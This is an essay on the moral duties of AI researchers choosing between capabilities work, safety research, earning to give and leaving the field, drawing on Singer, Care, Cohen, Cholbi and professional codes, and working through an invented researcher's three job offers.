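# What morality asks of AI researchers in their choice of work: safety research, earning and giving, and refusing lucrative posts

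## The decision an AI researcher faces

The ethics of career choice in AI concerns which jobs people who can build advanced AI may take and which, if any, they must take. It draws on two older debates in moral philosophy, about how much well-off people owe to strangers and when it is wrong to take part in work that may do harm. Both debates apply to researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples). These researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and many of them believe that the technology they work on could cause a catastrophe.

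Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two team leaders still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern rises with seniority, and that companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. Earlier, in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

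Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, so they would be expected to worry more than most. The signatories are also a minority, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone employ more than 9,000 people. But some people who build the models worry too. Nicholas Joseph, an early Anthropic employee responsible for training its model, wrote in a July petition that a rapid acceleration in capabilities "might be dangerous for society", according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*.

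Pay has grown along with the alarm, and most of it comes as equity, meaning shares in the employer or options to buy them at a fixed price. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplied that price by the roughly 2.8 billion shares tied to employees' options and stock awards, then divided by a workforce of 5,300 to get nearly $44 million per employee. The calculation leaves out what option holders must pay for their shares, which averages $2.91 a share and lowers the result by about $1 million. The uneven spread matters far more, because most of the gain goes to the 940 or so people who had joined by the end of 2024. The company has not disclosed what any individual holds.

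Outside estimates of that spread differ widely. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites the research firm Sacra, which put about 2,800 current and former employees at $1 million or more. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from the share marketplace Hill that put about 5,100 current employees above $1 million. The gap may arise partly because Sacra counted only vested equity, which employees have already earned through time at the company, and most of Anthropic's stock awards vest over four years. On either estimate, thousands of people whose work bears on the risks of AI no longer need a salary, and some have already pledged part of their shares to charity.

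### Five options

One option for a researcher with the skills these companies want is to do capabilities work for one of them, meaning research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, such as training larger models, improving their design or finding better data. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, holds that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies, including sales and recruitment, probably speed up the arrival of very powerful AI. Some people defend capabilities work on moral grounds, arguing that a careful company may need to stay at the front of the field to set safety standards that others copy, or to test the most advanced systems for danger. Anthropic describes itself in roughly these terms. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),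 the document it filed before selling shares, states its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which it must balance against its stockholders' financial interests. A researcher would have to look into whether a given company lives up to that before relying on the argument.

She could instead do safety research at the same company. Safety research aims to reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting systems to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). The case for doing it there is mostly about access. According to 80,000 Hours, an insider would have stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than an outsider.

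Safety work and capabilities work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a standard example. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, and it has helped them control models. It has also made the models more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. A job title with "safety" in it is therefore not enough to classify the work, which is why the definitions above are based on the work's main effect.

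Safety research outside the frontier companies is a third possibility. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research develop tests for dangerous capabilities, governments run bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and several universities have research groups. An outside researcher gives up some access, and nearly always some pay. In return she runs less risk of contributing to the harm she wants to prevent, and less risk that her colleagues and her shares will gradually change her mind. 80,000 Hours thinks that either setting can be the better one, depending on the person and the role. (It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, which is worth knowing when one reads its case for working inside.)

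Another option is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income. The job need not be in AI and could, for example, be at a trading firm. But the best-paid job offered to an AI researcher may well be in capabilities work, in which case earning to give is a form of the first option rather than an alternative to it. The donations then come from the same work that may be causing the harm, which makes the option harder to judge than it looks.

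Finally, a researcher can refuse these jobs or leave the industry. Someone who does this might write software for a hospital and never mention AI risk again. Coxon instead turned to protest. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI systems, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes.

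### The concepts

A duty of beneficence is a duty to help others, as distinct from a duty not to harm them. If a stranger collapses on a railway platform and you have a phone, you ought to call an ambulance, even though you didn't cause the collapse. Nearly everyone accepts some duty of this kind, but people disagree about how much it requires, and in particular about whether it can constrain a person's choice of career.

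A moral constraint limits what one may do to others, even when doing it would bring more good overall. It would be wrong for a hospital accountant to empty a patient's savings account, even to send the money to a clinic that saves more lives. Beneficence gives her a reason to find money for the clinic, but the constraint rules out taking it from the patient.

An act is required if it would be wrong not to do it, and permissible if it is not wrong to do it. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to omit. Calling an ambulance for someone who needs one is required. Most people consider giving a kidney to a stranger supererogatory. They admire the donor but do not blame people who don't donate. Much of the disagreement about AI careers is over whether taking a low-paid safety job is more like calling the ambulance or giving the kidney.

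Expected value is a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

expected value = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

Suppose that one project will certainly save 5 lives, while another has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The risky project has the higher expected value, 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Much AI safety work resembles the risky project, but its probability of success is also unknown.

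The last concept is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a surgeon performs 200 operations a year at a hospital that would otherwise have hired someone able to perform 190, her counterfactual impact at that hospital is 10 operations a year. A full calculation would also include what the other surgeon does instead and what the first would have done elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a company would have filled a harmful post anyway, the person who takes it may make things only slightly worse, though whether that excuses her is a separate question.

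### Dana's three offers

Dana is an invented researcher, and so are her job offers. She works on machine learning, she is good enough for companies to compete over her, and she thinks that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. She has three offers:

- Offer A: capabilities work at a frontier AI company, at $1,000,000 a year.
- Offer B: safety research at the same company, at $700,000 a year.
- Offer C: safety research at a non-profit, at $200,000 a year.

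Each figure is total pay before tax, with any equity valued on the day of the offer. Choosing B over A costs Dana $300,000 a year, and choosing C over A costs her $800,000. She can also earn to give by taking A, living on what C pays, and giving away the other $800,000 a year, before tax. Or she can turn down all three offers.

Offer A is not extravagant by the standards of 2026. Anthropic advertised a role with a starting salary of $500,000 plus equity, for which experience of training large language models counts in a candidate's favour. OpenAI has to report base salaries to the US government when it hires from abroad, and according to Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* these run from $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists. Employees also receive stock, worth about $1.5 million each on average, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech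 Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) calculates from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary that its 110 staff, including people in sales and marketing, received an average of about $3.1 million each in 2025, roughly a third of it in salary and the rest in shares. A few enormous packages pull up the stock and British averages, so they do not show what a typical researcher earns. Still, a real researcher in Dana's position might well get more than $1,000,000.

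The nearest public figure for offer B is for a senior post. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, to deal with the risks of its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Even a modest grant of shares would bring the total above $700,000. The pay gap between A and B is an assumption, because the job titles in OpenAI's filings do not separate safety researchers from their colleagues, and a company could easily pay both the same. If it did, Dana would give up no pay by choosing B over A, and how much money she must give up for safety research would matter only when she compared either job with C.

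The $200,000 for offer C is also a round number chosen for the example. Outside employers almost certainly pay less than the AI companies, and 80,000 Hours notes that government institutes recruit at a disadvantage because they cannot match the companies' pay. But even this offer, Dana's worst paid, would not mean hardship, since it is nearly four times the median full-time salary in the United Kingdom, which Infobae puts at about $52,300.

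Her figures also leave out the kind of luck that Anthropic's early staff had. According to a New York Times analysis that Weinberg reports, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average hold about $66 million of stock once it vests. Dana should not plan on a similar gain, because Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its public offering and would have to reach about $99 trillion for shares bought at that price to rise 66-fold.

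### The order of the questions

Dana has reasons to settle other questions before asking which offer does the most good, though someone with quantitative training would naturally start there. She first needs to know which duties apply to her: whether beneficence covers her work as well as her money, and whether an AI researcher owes anything that a well-paid dentist does not. Next she needs to work out which offers those duties rule out, since she need not compare offers that it would be wrong to accept. Only then does it make sense to estimate and compare the difference each remaining option makes. After that, she still has to ask how much of her income and her preferences morality can require her to give up.

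The order matters because a job can do a lot of good and still be impermissible. Imagine that Dana takes offer A, gives away $500,000 a year and saves many lives with it. If the work itself wrongly exposes other people to a serious risk, the donations do not make it acceptable, just as helping the clinic's patients does not make it acceptable to empty the savings account. Someone who calculates the benefits first can easily miss this, because the job already looks very good by the time they consider the constraint. 80,000 Hours similarly worries that people can justify unethical actions by arguing that a somewhat harmful job now will let them do more good later, but it does not conclude that this argument always fails.

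Knowing that an offer is permissible does not settle whether it is required. If all three offers are permissible and C would do the most good, Dana does not necessarily act wrongly by taking B. Taking C instead would cost her another $500,000 a year, and might be more like giving the kidney than like calling the ambulance.

Some philosophers would reject this sequence. Act consequentialists hold that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, so they apply no constraints before the comparison and set no limit afterward on what morality can demand. They would say that if C does the most good, Dana must take C. They can still follow the same order, but only the comparison will affect their answer, whereas for everyone else the questions before and after it can also change the answer.

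## What affluence requires, and whether it extends from money to work

Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about how much well-off people owe to strangers, largely in response to Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal who lacked food, shelter and medical care, but he meant his argument to cover any suffering that affluent people could relieve.

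### Singer's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. Someone who can prevent something bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do so.
3. Affluent people can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and most of what they would otherwise buy is not of comparable importance.

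It follows that affluent people act wrongly if they don't give. Most people consider such gifts good but not required, but Singer thinks they are mistaken. Someone who buys new clothes to look well dressed, when her old ones would keep her warm, could have used the money to stop another person from starving.

Singer's argument depends mainly on the second premise, which he supports with a now famous case. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning in it, you ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though you will get your clothes muddy. A sacrifice is of "comparable moral importance", in his sense, if it involves causing something equally bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to bring about a good that matters as much as the harm you could prevent. Because he includes acts that are wrong in themselves among these sacrifices, his principle allows for moral constraints,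 so the hospital accountant could not cite him in her defence.

Singer also offers a moderate version of the premise for readers who find this strong one too demanding. It requires people to prevent something very bad only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Suppose you could save a stranger's life, but only by losing a finger. The strong version requires you to give up the finger because it matters much less than a life, while the moderate version lets you keep it because losing a finger is still a morally significant sacrifice.

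Singer believes the strong version is correct. It requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve, which would leave them living almost like the refugees. The moderate version might let them stop earlier, since impoverishing one's own family is a significant harm. It would still rule out most spending on luxuries, and Singer expected the consumer society to shrink or disappear if people followed it.

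Neither version makes an exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help. Singer considers someone who reasons that he need give only £5 because £5 from everybody in his position would be enough. That would be right if everybody gave £5. Most people won't, so he should give more, since a larger gift will prevent more suffering. In the same way, he would still have to save the child if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing.

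Some people reject the argument because they deny that we must save the child drowning in the pond. Parr, in *From philanthropy to philanthropists*, mentions libertarians who would praise someone for saving the child but would not call it wrong to walk on. Many more people accept that they would have to save the child, but suspect that some difference between the pond and a distant famine means they don't have to help there.

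Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) examines those differences using pairs of cases. In one case, a driver meets a trespasser who has badly cut his leg on barbed wire. The driver refuses to take him to hospital because the blood would do over $5,000 of damage to his vintage car's seats, and the man loses the leg. In the other, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF asking for $100, which would have saved more than thirty children. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person who threw away the letter, although helping would have cost the driver more and done less good. Unger attributes the difference to psychological factors, such as how conspicuous the victim is, and concludes that well-off people must give away most of what they own and much of what they earn. His cases show that these common reactions are hard to reconcile, but they don't prove which one to give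 up, and a reader could decide instead that she had been too hard on the driver.

### The 10 percent benchmark

Few people accept anything like this. Singer observed that his contemporaries would think a wealthy man very generous if he gave 5 percent of his income to famine relief, and that they didn't blame people who gave nothing.

A higher benchmark is the 10% Pledge of Giving What We Can, an organisation that Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded under the influence of Singer's essay. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, 11,189 people have promised to give a tenth of their income. People who take the pledge adopt a norm for themselves and need not think that everyone else acts wrongly. Still, it gives a rough idea of what unusually conscientious people consider a serious but bearable commitment.

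Dana would find the pledge easy to bear. If she took the capabilities job (offer A), she would give $100,000 and keep $900,000 before tax, four and a half times her entire salary at the non-profit (offer C). From C she would give $20,000. Singer's principle would require a much larger share of the salary from A because, unlike a flat percentage, it depends on what the remaining money would buy. The pledge also doesn't affect which job she takes, since she could keep it in any of them.

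### From money to careers

A duty to prevent harm seems to extend from money to work. Singer's second premise applies to what people have the power to prevent, whatever the means. If Dana must give up income to prevent great harm, and her work could prevent more of it, the same premise seems to require her to choose that work. Singer himself wrote that, given the state of the world, people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, though he allowed that those who wear themselves out will help less.

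Parr argues that what affluence requires extends to careers, and thinks it fetishistic to care only about donations if some other means would do more. Work might do more because it adds to what a person gives. Someone who donates and also works in international development contributes more than someone who only donates. A career is also more visible than a bank transfer, and many people will do their share only if they know that others are doing theirs. In an example Parr borrows from the philosopher Andrew Walton, Clive can either donate to a good cause or mend broken playground rides. Deborah will help only if she is sure that Clive has helped, and she might not notice a donation or might not count it as a real contribution, so Clive may achieve more by mending the rides.

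The comparison with the donor is less helpful for Dana, because changing jobs would also change her income. If she takes C, she loses up to $800,000 a year that she could have donated. Parr leaves open the empirical question of whether people do more good through directly useful work or through a highly paid career and larger donations. He concludes that people ought to be willing to use their careers against injustice in one way or another, and that a fairly wide range of careers could satisfy this duty. He thinks those who are unwilling act wrongly, although they may not deserve blame.

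Few philosophers have written about the ethics of career choice. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, noted that the small literature had mostly asked whether a person may choose a non-altruistic career at all. One of its main texts is Norman Care's "Career Choice" (*Ethics*, 1984), whose position Care developed in later books. Kovac (2007), in *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research*, summarizes Care's argument. Much of the world's population is destitute, the gap between rich and poor countries is enormous, and existing aid is plainly inadequate. Care concludes that competent people must therefore put service to others ahead of self-realization when they make major decisions, including the choice of a career. By competent people he means those who are in a position both to fulfil themselves and to help others. He holds that they must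 consider future generations too.

The duty Care describes depends on the state of the world. If everyone were well enough off to pursue projects of their own, he would let people choose their careers for themselves. He would also give them more freedom if institutions relieved deprivation effectively. He demands heavy sacrifice from individuals because governments and charities have failed to do enough.

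Kovac, a chemist, applies this to scientists, but as an ideal rather than a requirement. A scientist who thinks only of service may lose her funding, and with it the ability to help anyone. Research that starts out producing toys for the rich sometimes ends up benefiting the poor. And scientists can work only on problems they are trained for. These are good reasons to be cautious about telling a scientist which research will serve others best, but they don't excuse someone who has a clear opportunity to help. The concerns about funding and training also hardly apply to Dana, who has the right training and a funded post on offer.

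The most demanding position is that people must choose whichever careers and jobs would do the most good overall. Cholbi, who rejects this position, calls it the maximalist view in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* and gives Unger's book as an example. The view goes further than Care's, which requires people to put service first but not to find the single most useful post. It also goes slightly further than the strong version of Singer's principle, which covers preventing harm but not creating extra benefits for people who are already doing well. For some people, the maximalist view may favour earning a lot and giving it away over direct work.

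### A claim over one's own labour

Dana might object that her labour belongs to her in a way that her surplus income does not. Her salary depends on investors, colleagues, customers and a legal system, so it seems reasonable that other people have some claim on it, but her time and abilities are part of her. Governments draw a similar distinction when they tax nearly everybody's income but seldom tell anyone which job to do.

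The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought the distinction between demanding money and demanding work was hard to maintain. He argued that if the state takes what you earned in five hours, it has in effect made you work five hours for other people, so taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour. He took this as a reason to reject such taxes. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, agrees that supporters of coercive taxation must also accept some temporary conscription of labour, but still supports the taxation.

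The objection fails even if we don't go as far as Fabre, because a right not to be forced to do something differs from a moral permission to refuse. Nobody may force you to answer a grieving friend's calls, but you might still act badly by ignoring them. Similarly, nobody may force Dana to take offer C, but it could still be wrong for her to turn it down. She has the same kind of right over the money in her bank account, and if Singer is correct about money, that right doesn't make it permissible for her to keep all of it.

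The egalitarian philosopher G. A. Cohen relied on a similar distinction in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, gives a simplified account of his case. A woman could be either a gardener or a doctor. She would do far more good as a doctor, but she prefers gardening and would switch only if medicine paid £50,000 instead of the £20,000 she earns as a gardener. If everyone earns £20,000 and she chooses freely, she will garden, and her would-be patients will lose out. If she gets £50,000 as a doctor, she and the patients are both better off, but pay is no longer equal. Society seems to have to give up equality, her freedom to choose, or a change that would benefit everyone involved. *Solving which trilemma?* contrasts John Rawls, who gave up equality by allowing incentives, with Cohen, who argued that society could have all three if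 people were committed to equality themselves. The woman would then freely choose to be a doctor for £20,000.

Cohen thinks she should do this if she would have a good life as a doctor, even if not the one she would like best. But he doesn't want the state to make her do it. Holbo explains that people might avoid studying biology for fear of being drafted as doctors, conscripted doctors might be sullen, and officials would have to find out how much each person really disliked medicine. These are reasons against conscription, but they don't give the woman a reason to choose gardening.

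Cohen's critics have attacked him from both sides. Fabre points out that his solution does not by itself establish a duty to become a doctor, since it shows only that the conflict disappears if the woman chooses medicine out of concern for others. But she also argues that egalitarians like Cohen ought to accept such a duty, and that his case against coerced labour fails because he supports coercive taxation. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, defends the gardener, arguing that people have a right to choose their occupation on the basis of a wide range of values and preferences. But Mackay is describing what justice permits in a society that meets Rawls's standards. The gardener could be just in his sense and still fail in beneficence, and Care would say that she does fail in a world as far from just as ours.

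Holbo agrees that if bombs were falling and there were too few doctors, nearly everyone would want the woman to give up gardening for medicine. But Holbo objects that a peacetime shortage may exist because the government won't let doctors earn more than £20,000. In that case the government should raise the cap, since one heroic doctor won't solve the problem. Holbo is right about the government, but the woman doesn't set wages, and her own patients would be better off with her than without her. She is like the bystander at the pond, who can pull out one child but can't solve the problem of unfenced ponds.

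Jacob Levy, commenting on Holbo's post, raised the better objection that wages carry information. Without them, the gardener may not know whether society needs another doctor, and this limits what one can expect of people who don't know where they are needed. Pay is a poor guide for Dana, though. The gap between A and C reflects how much a company will pay for capabilities work and how much a non-profit can afford for safety. It leaves out what her work is worth to the people who would suffer in a catastrophe, because they aren't the ones offering to pay her.

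### How deeply work shapes a life

Losing a career one loves is worse than losing money one would have spent on luxuries. Cholbi calls the choice of a career "identity-based", because it helps to determine who a person will become, and he compares it to marriage. In his example, Stella wants to marry Truman, and her family and their friends hope he will accept. Truman likes Stella, but marrying her would devastate him. He has no duty to marry her, even if everyone else would gain more than he would lose. Cholbi thinks people are entitled to similar freedom in choosing a career.

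The comparison is too weak to support Cholbi's conclusion. The people who want Truman to marry face bitter disappointment, whereas the people in Singer's argument face death. Strangers may well have some claim on a doctor's skills, but Stella can hardly have a claim on Truman's love. Holbo's wartime case is closer, and most people think that the gardener in it must give up the work she identifies with. Care also accepted how deep this attachment goes, and Cholbi quotes his remark that "one may be, in important part, one's career", but Care still thought that service had to come first.

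The depth of the attachment seems to be a reason against leaving that can be outweighed, and how much it matters depends on the version of Singer's principle. Abandoning work that is central to your life is clearly a morally significant sacrifice, like losing a finger, so the moderate version doesn't require it. The strong version does, as long as the harm prevented is much worse. Someone might reply that self-realization is a duty. *Should I Become an Academic?* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, cites Kant's view that people must not let their talents rust. But Dana would use her talents in safety research too.

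Not everyone can honestly appeal to self-realization, either. Cohen's gardener would abandon her garden for another £30,000, which makes it hard for her to claim that she can't abandon it for the sake of the sick. Dana could ask herself whether she would take offer C if it paid $1,000,000. If she would, her attachment to capabilities work is mostly an attachment to the salary. This test would identify a fair number of excuses, but it isn't conclusive, because people can accept compensation for a real loss, and she might need the money for something just as important to her, such as caring for a disabled child.

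Dana faces a further difficulty if she relies on Cholbi, because he distinguishes a career, which is a kind of work such as biochemistry, from a job, which is a particular post. He gives people wide freedom over careers, but holds that in choosing a job they must do their fair share to improve the world. Dana would be a machine learning researcher under both A and C, so she appears to be choosing a job. Moving from training models to testing them for danger would change her working life, but much less than moving from gardening to medicine. Still, Cholbi's fair share is far less than the maximalist view requires. He imagines a biochemist, Gina, who can either do laboratory research that she enjoys or lobby for a drug that could help hundreds of premature babies a year. He thinks she may choose the laboratory, because otherwise she would have to put her own interests aside whenever another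 such offer came along, and because other people could do the lobbying.

### Giving money away and never earning it

Dana would be left with $200,000 a year whether she took offer A and gave away the rest or took offer C, which pays only that much. Someone might accept that she must share what she has but deny that morality governs what she earns or forgoes.

Suppose one person has $50,000 in the bank that she doesn't need, and her neighbour could earn $50,000 from a month of consulting, which he would quite enjoy. If a gift of that size would save several lives, and she ought to make it, he can't excuse himself just by pointing out that he hasn't earned the money yet, because whether he already has it makes no difference in itself. He would have a better excuse if he hated consulting, or if the month would keep him from something important, but those excuses concern his labour and his life,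 so they raise the objections above again.

Whether Dana gives money away or never earns it does affect how much good she does. If she gives away $800,000, somebody receives it, whereas if she takes C, the frontier company keeps the $800,000 or pays it to someone else, and any good must come from her work. Her lower salary would help only if the non-profit would otherwise have paid her more. If it had been willing to pay $250,000 and she accepted $200,000, it would have another $50,000 to spend on its research. Similarly, Parr suggests that if more people wanted to work in international development, pay there might fall and free up money for other uses. In Dana's case, most of the sacrifice would benefit only the company she turned down.

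### Offers A and C under each version

Dana can work out part of what Singer's principle requires before she knows how effective safety research is. She needs to assume only that money can prevent something very bad somewhere in the world, which Singer considered beyond dispute. Suppose also, for now, that offer A involves nothing wrong in itself.

If she takes A and keeps the whole salary for herself, she acts wrongly on both versions, because much of what she would buy with her last few hundred thousand dollars a year is not morally significant, let alone comparable to a life. The 10 percent pledge would not be enough, because the same is true of much of what the remaining $900,000 would buy.

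Whether she must take C depends partly on whether it would prevent any harm that she could not prevent from A. If it would, then on the moderate version losing luxuries would not excuse her from taking it, since she could live comfortably on $200,000. A deep attachment to the work she would give up might excuse her, and so might the good that her donations from A would do. If she would otherwise give away $800,000 a year and save lives with it, taking C means sacrificing those lives, which is obviously morally significant. Read literally, the moderate version therefore permits either C or A with large donations, and rules out only A without them.

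The strong version leaves much less freedom, because it compares the size of the sacrifice with the size of the harm. If C would prevent far more harm than $800,000 a year in donations, she must take C, even if she would enjoy the work less. If the donations would prevent far more, she must take A and give. She may choose freely only if the two are roughly equal, or if one of them would require a sacrifice about as bad as the harm it would prevent.

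If she took C, both versions would still require her to give away some of her salary. The moderate version would require her to give what she spends on luxuries. The strong version would require far more, though by Singer's reasoning about overwork she could keep whatever she needs to do the job well.

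## Whether AI researchers owe more than other well-paid people

Singer's principle applies to a dentist who earns $1,000,000 a year just as it applies to Dana. If AI researchers owe something that the dentist doesn't, it must be because of what they can do (capacity), what they have done (contribution), what they have gained (benefit) or what they know (profession). Philosophers use versions of the first three grounds when they argue about whether the cost of climate change should fall on the countries that can best afford it, those that emitted most, or those that profited from the emissions.

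### Capacity

If a passenger collapses on a plane and the crew ask for a doctor, a doctor on board has to get up because she can help and the other passengers can't. She has this duty even though she didn't cause the illness and may be no kinder than they are. By the same reasoning, if advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and few people can do the research to prevent it, those few have a duty to do it.

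Only a small part of the field works on safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at a set of AI research venues and found that 1,282 (6.4 percent) were about safety in 2025, up from 34 (0.5 percent) in 2020. These figures leave out unpublished work inside companies, and they don't measure how many people could write safety papers. Many of the researchers who wrote the other papers could probably learn to do safety work. If so, Dana is more like one of two hundred doctors on the plane, each of whom should still check that someone has got up to help.

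The best objection is that the doctor gives up an hour, whereas Dana would give up years of her working life. If the ability to help were enough to create a duty that large, a doctor who had trained for ten years would have to spend her life responding to emergencies, while a passenger who had spent those years at leisure would owe almost nothing. This is a good reason to limit what people owe because of their abilities, but it doesn't show that they owe nothing. It also suggests that the duty is just the ordinary duty of beneficence, applied to someone with a rare skill. The dentist has the same duty, but she would have to meet it in some other way.

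### Contribution

Someone who accidentally spills oil on a road has to clean it up or warn other drivers, even if nobody has skidded yet and a passer-by could clean it up just as well. People who helped to build a dangerous technology seem to have a similar duty to make it less dangerous, even if they did nothing wrong. Contribution differs in this way from complicity, which means sharing in a wrong.

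Even people with little capacity to reduce AI risk may have a responsibility because they contribute to it. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023), the software designer Andy Matuschak writes that he had long thought of AI risk as "someone else's problem", because it didn't suit his abilities and he had no useful ideas about it. This changed when he began to have ideas for systems that would use large language models. He was no better at reducing the risk than before, but he might now be adding to it, and he wondered whether he had an obligation to stop.

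An engineer might object that she was only one of thousands of people who built a frontier model. She may also have done her part years ago, before anyone could have foreseen the danger. That timing excuses her from blame but not from helping to repair the damage. Her small share in the work is a harder objection to answer. If 5,000 people contributed equally to a risk, perhaps each of them owes only a five-thousandth of the repair. Singer rejects this kind of reasoning about famine relief, but a duty based on contribution is a duty to deal with the results of one's own actions, so it makes sense for it to depend on how much a person did. It may therefore require little of most engineers and a great deal of the people who led the work.

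Safety researchers are not automatically exempt from any extra duty that comes from contributing to AI risk. Someone who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made models more useful, may have contributed more to the risk than a capabilities engineer whose project failed.

### Benefit

Suppose a company saves money by neglecting a dam and passes the savings on to its shareholders. A shareholder who inherited her shares last month didn't create the danger, but she profits from it while the villagers below the dam live with it, and she seems to owe them something. An employee with shares in a frontier AI company is in a similar position if the company makes more money by taking risks with other people's safety.

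The trouble with this argument is that it seems to imply that nearly everyone owes something. Many people's pension funds hold shares in technology companies, and many more people use the models. The villagers may get cheap electricity from the dam, just as the people AI endangers may get better medicine from it.

The argument still holds if the debt depends on the size of the gain. A pensioner with $300 in AI shares owes almost nothing, while a retired engineer with $20 million may owe a lot. But he owes only what he gained from the risk. If his shares would have been worth $15 million had the company taken every reasonable precaution, he owes at most $5 million. Nobody can calculate this figure, and it would be zero if the company did take every reasonable precaution. It is also unclear whom he should pay. If he divided $5 million among everyone in the world, each person would get less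 than a tenth of a cent, so he would do better to spend it on reducing the risk.

### Profession

A structural engineer who notices a crack in a bridge should report it, even if she didn't build the bridge and nobody pays her to inspect it. Most people who cross it can't tell a dangerous crack from a harmless one, and they depend on those who can. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, applies similar reasoning to AI. Government agencies that buy software to help them make decisions usually can't assess how it works, so Dent holds that the people with the technical knowledge have to be open about it. Two researchers had filed 42 requests for information about such software in 23 American states, and only one jurisdiction could describe the algorithms and how they were developed. The public is even less able to assess a frontier model that a company hasn't released.

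Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a recent example of an expert warning the public. He argued that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its rush towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). But a duty to warn the public does not require a researcher to resign, and one who stays may learn more that the public needs to know.

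AI researchers may not have all the duties that doctors have. Only licensed doctors may practise, and they accept duties to the public in return, whereas anyone may train a model. But an engineer who finds a crack has a duty to report it because of what she knows, not because she has a licence, so AI researchers could have a similar duty. A more important difference is that AI researchers disagree about whether there is a comparable danger in their field. A researcher who thinks there is should therefore describe what she has observed and make clear that some of her colleagues interpret it differently.

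### What professional codes require

Professional societies have written duties like these into their codes. The current code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, dates from 2018. It says members must make the public good their central concern, take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems, and report signs of danger. If their managers do nothing, members may have to blow the whistle, though they should first assess the danger carefully because a mistaken alarm can also do harm. The IEEE, a society of engineers, commits its members to putting public safety first and promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public.

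The Montreal Declaration, a 2017 set of principles for AI, also applies to people outside professional societies. *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (Luccioni and Bengio, 2019) quotes its rule that "every person involved in AI development must exercise caution" by anticipating harmful consequences and trying to avoid them.

These rules cover how a researcher works and what she discloses, but not where she should work. The older Software Engineering Code of Ethics, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved in 1999, comes closer, because it says engineers should avoid associations with organisations that conflict with the code. A company that hid a known danger from the public would conflict with it, since engineers must also disclose such dangers. It is much less clear whether a company that publishes its risk assessments and goes on building does. A rule like this can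 steer Dana away from a bad employer, but it can't require her to choose the non-profit (offer C) over some other acceptable job.

These codes also have little force. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its rules, but nobody needs to be a member to work at a frontier company.

Luccioni and Bengio address the choice of employer, though they offer their own view rather than a rule. They believe researchers share a responsibility to consider ethics when choosing what to work on and for which organisation, and they suggest that researchers ask who will benefit or suffer from the technology and how the job fits their own values. They hope everyone will see what is wrong with autonomous weapons and automatic surveillance, but consider software that beats the stock market open to debate. PhD students writing on the Stanford AI Lab blog recommend that researchers read a company's stated principles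 before joining and protest if an employer acts unethically. This advice is sensible, but it leaves Dana to decide by her own values, so it can't show that taking offer A would be wrong.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys have found broad support among AI researchers for safety research, but they show less about what researchers think they personally owe. In the newest, a Cybernews poll from October 2026, nearly 40 percent of the 103 participating researchers wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A researcher could want this and still accept a job at a frontier company, because her refusal alone would hardly slow the work.

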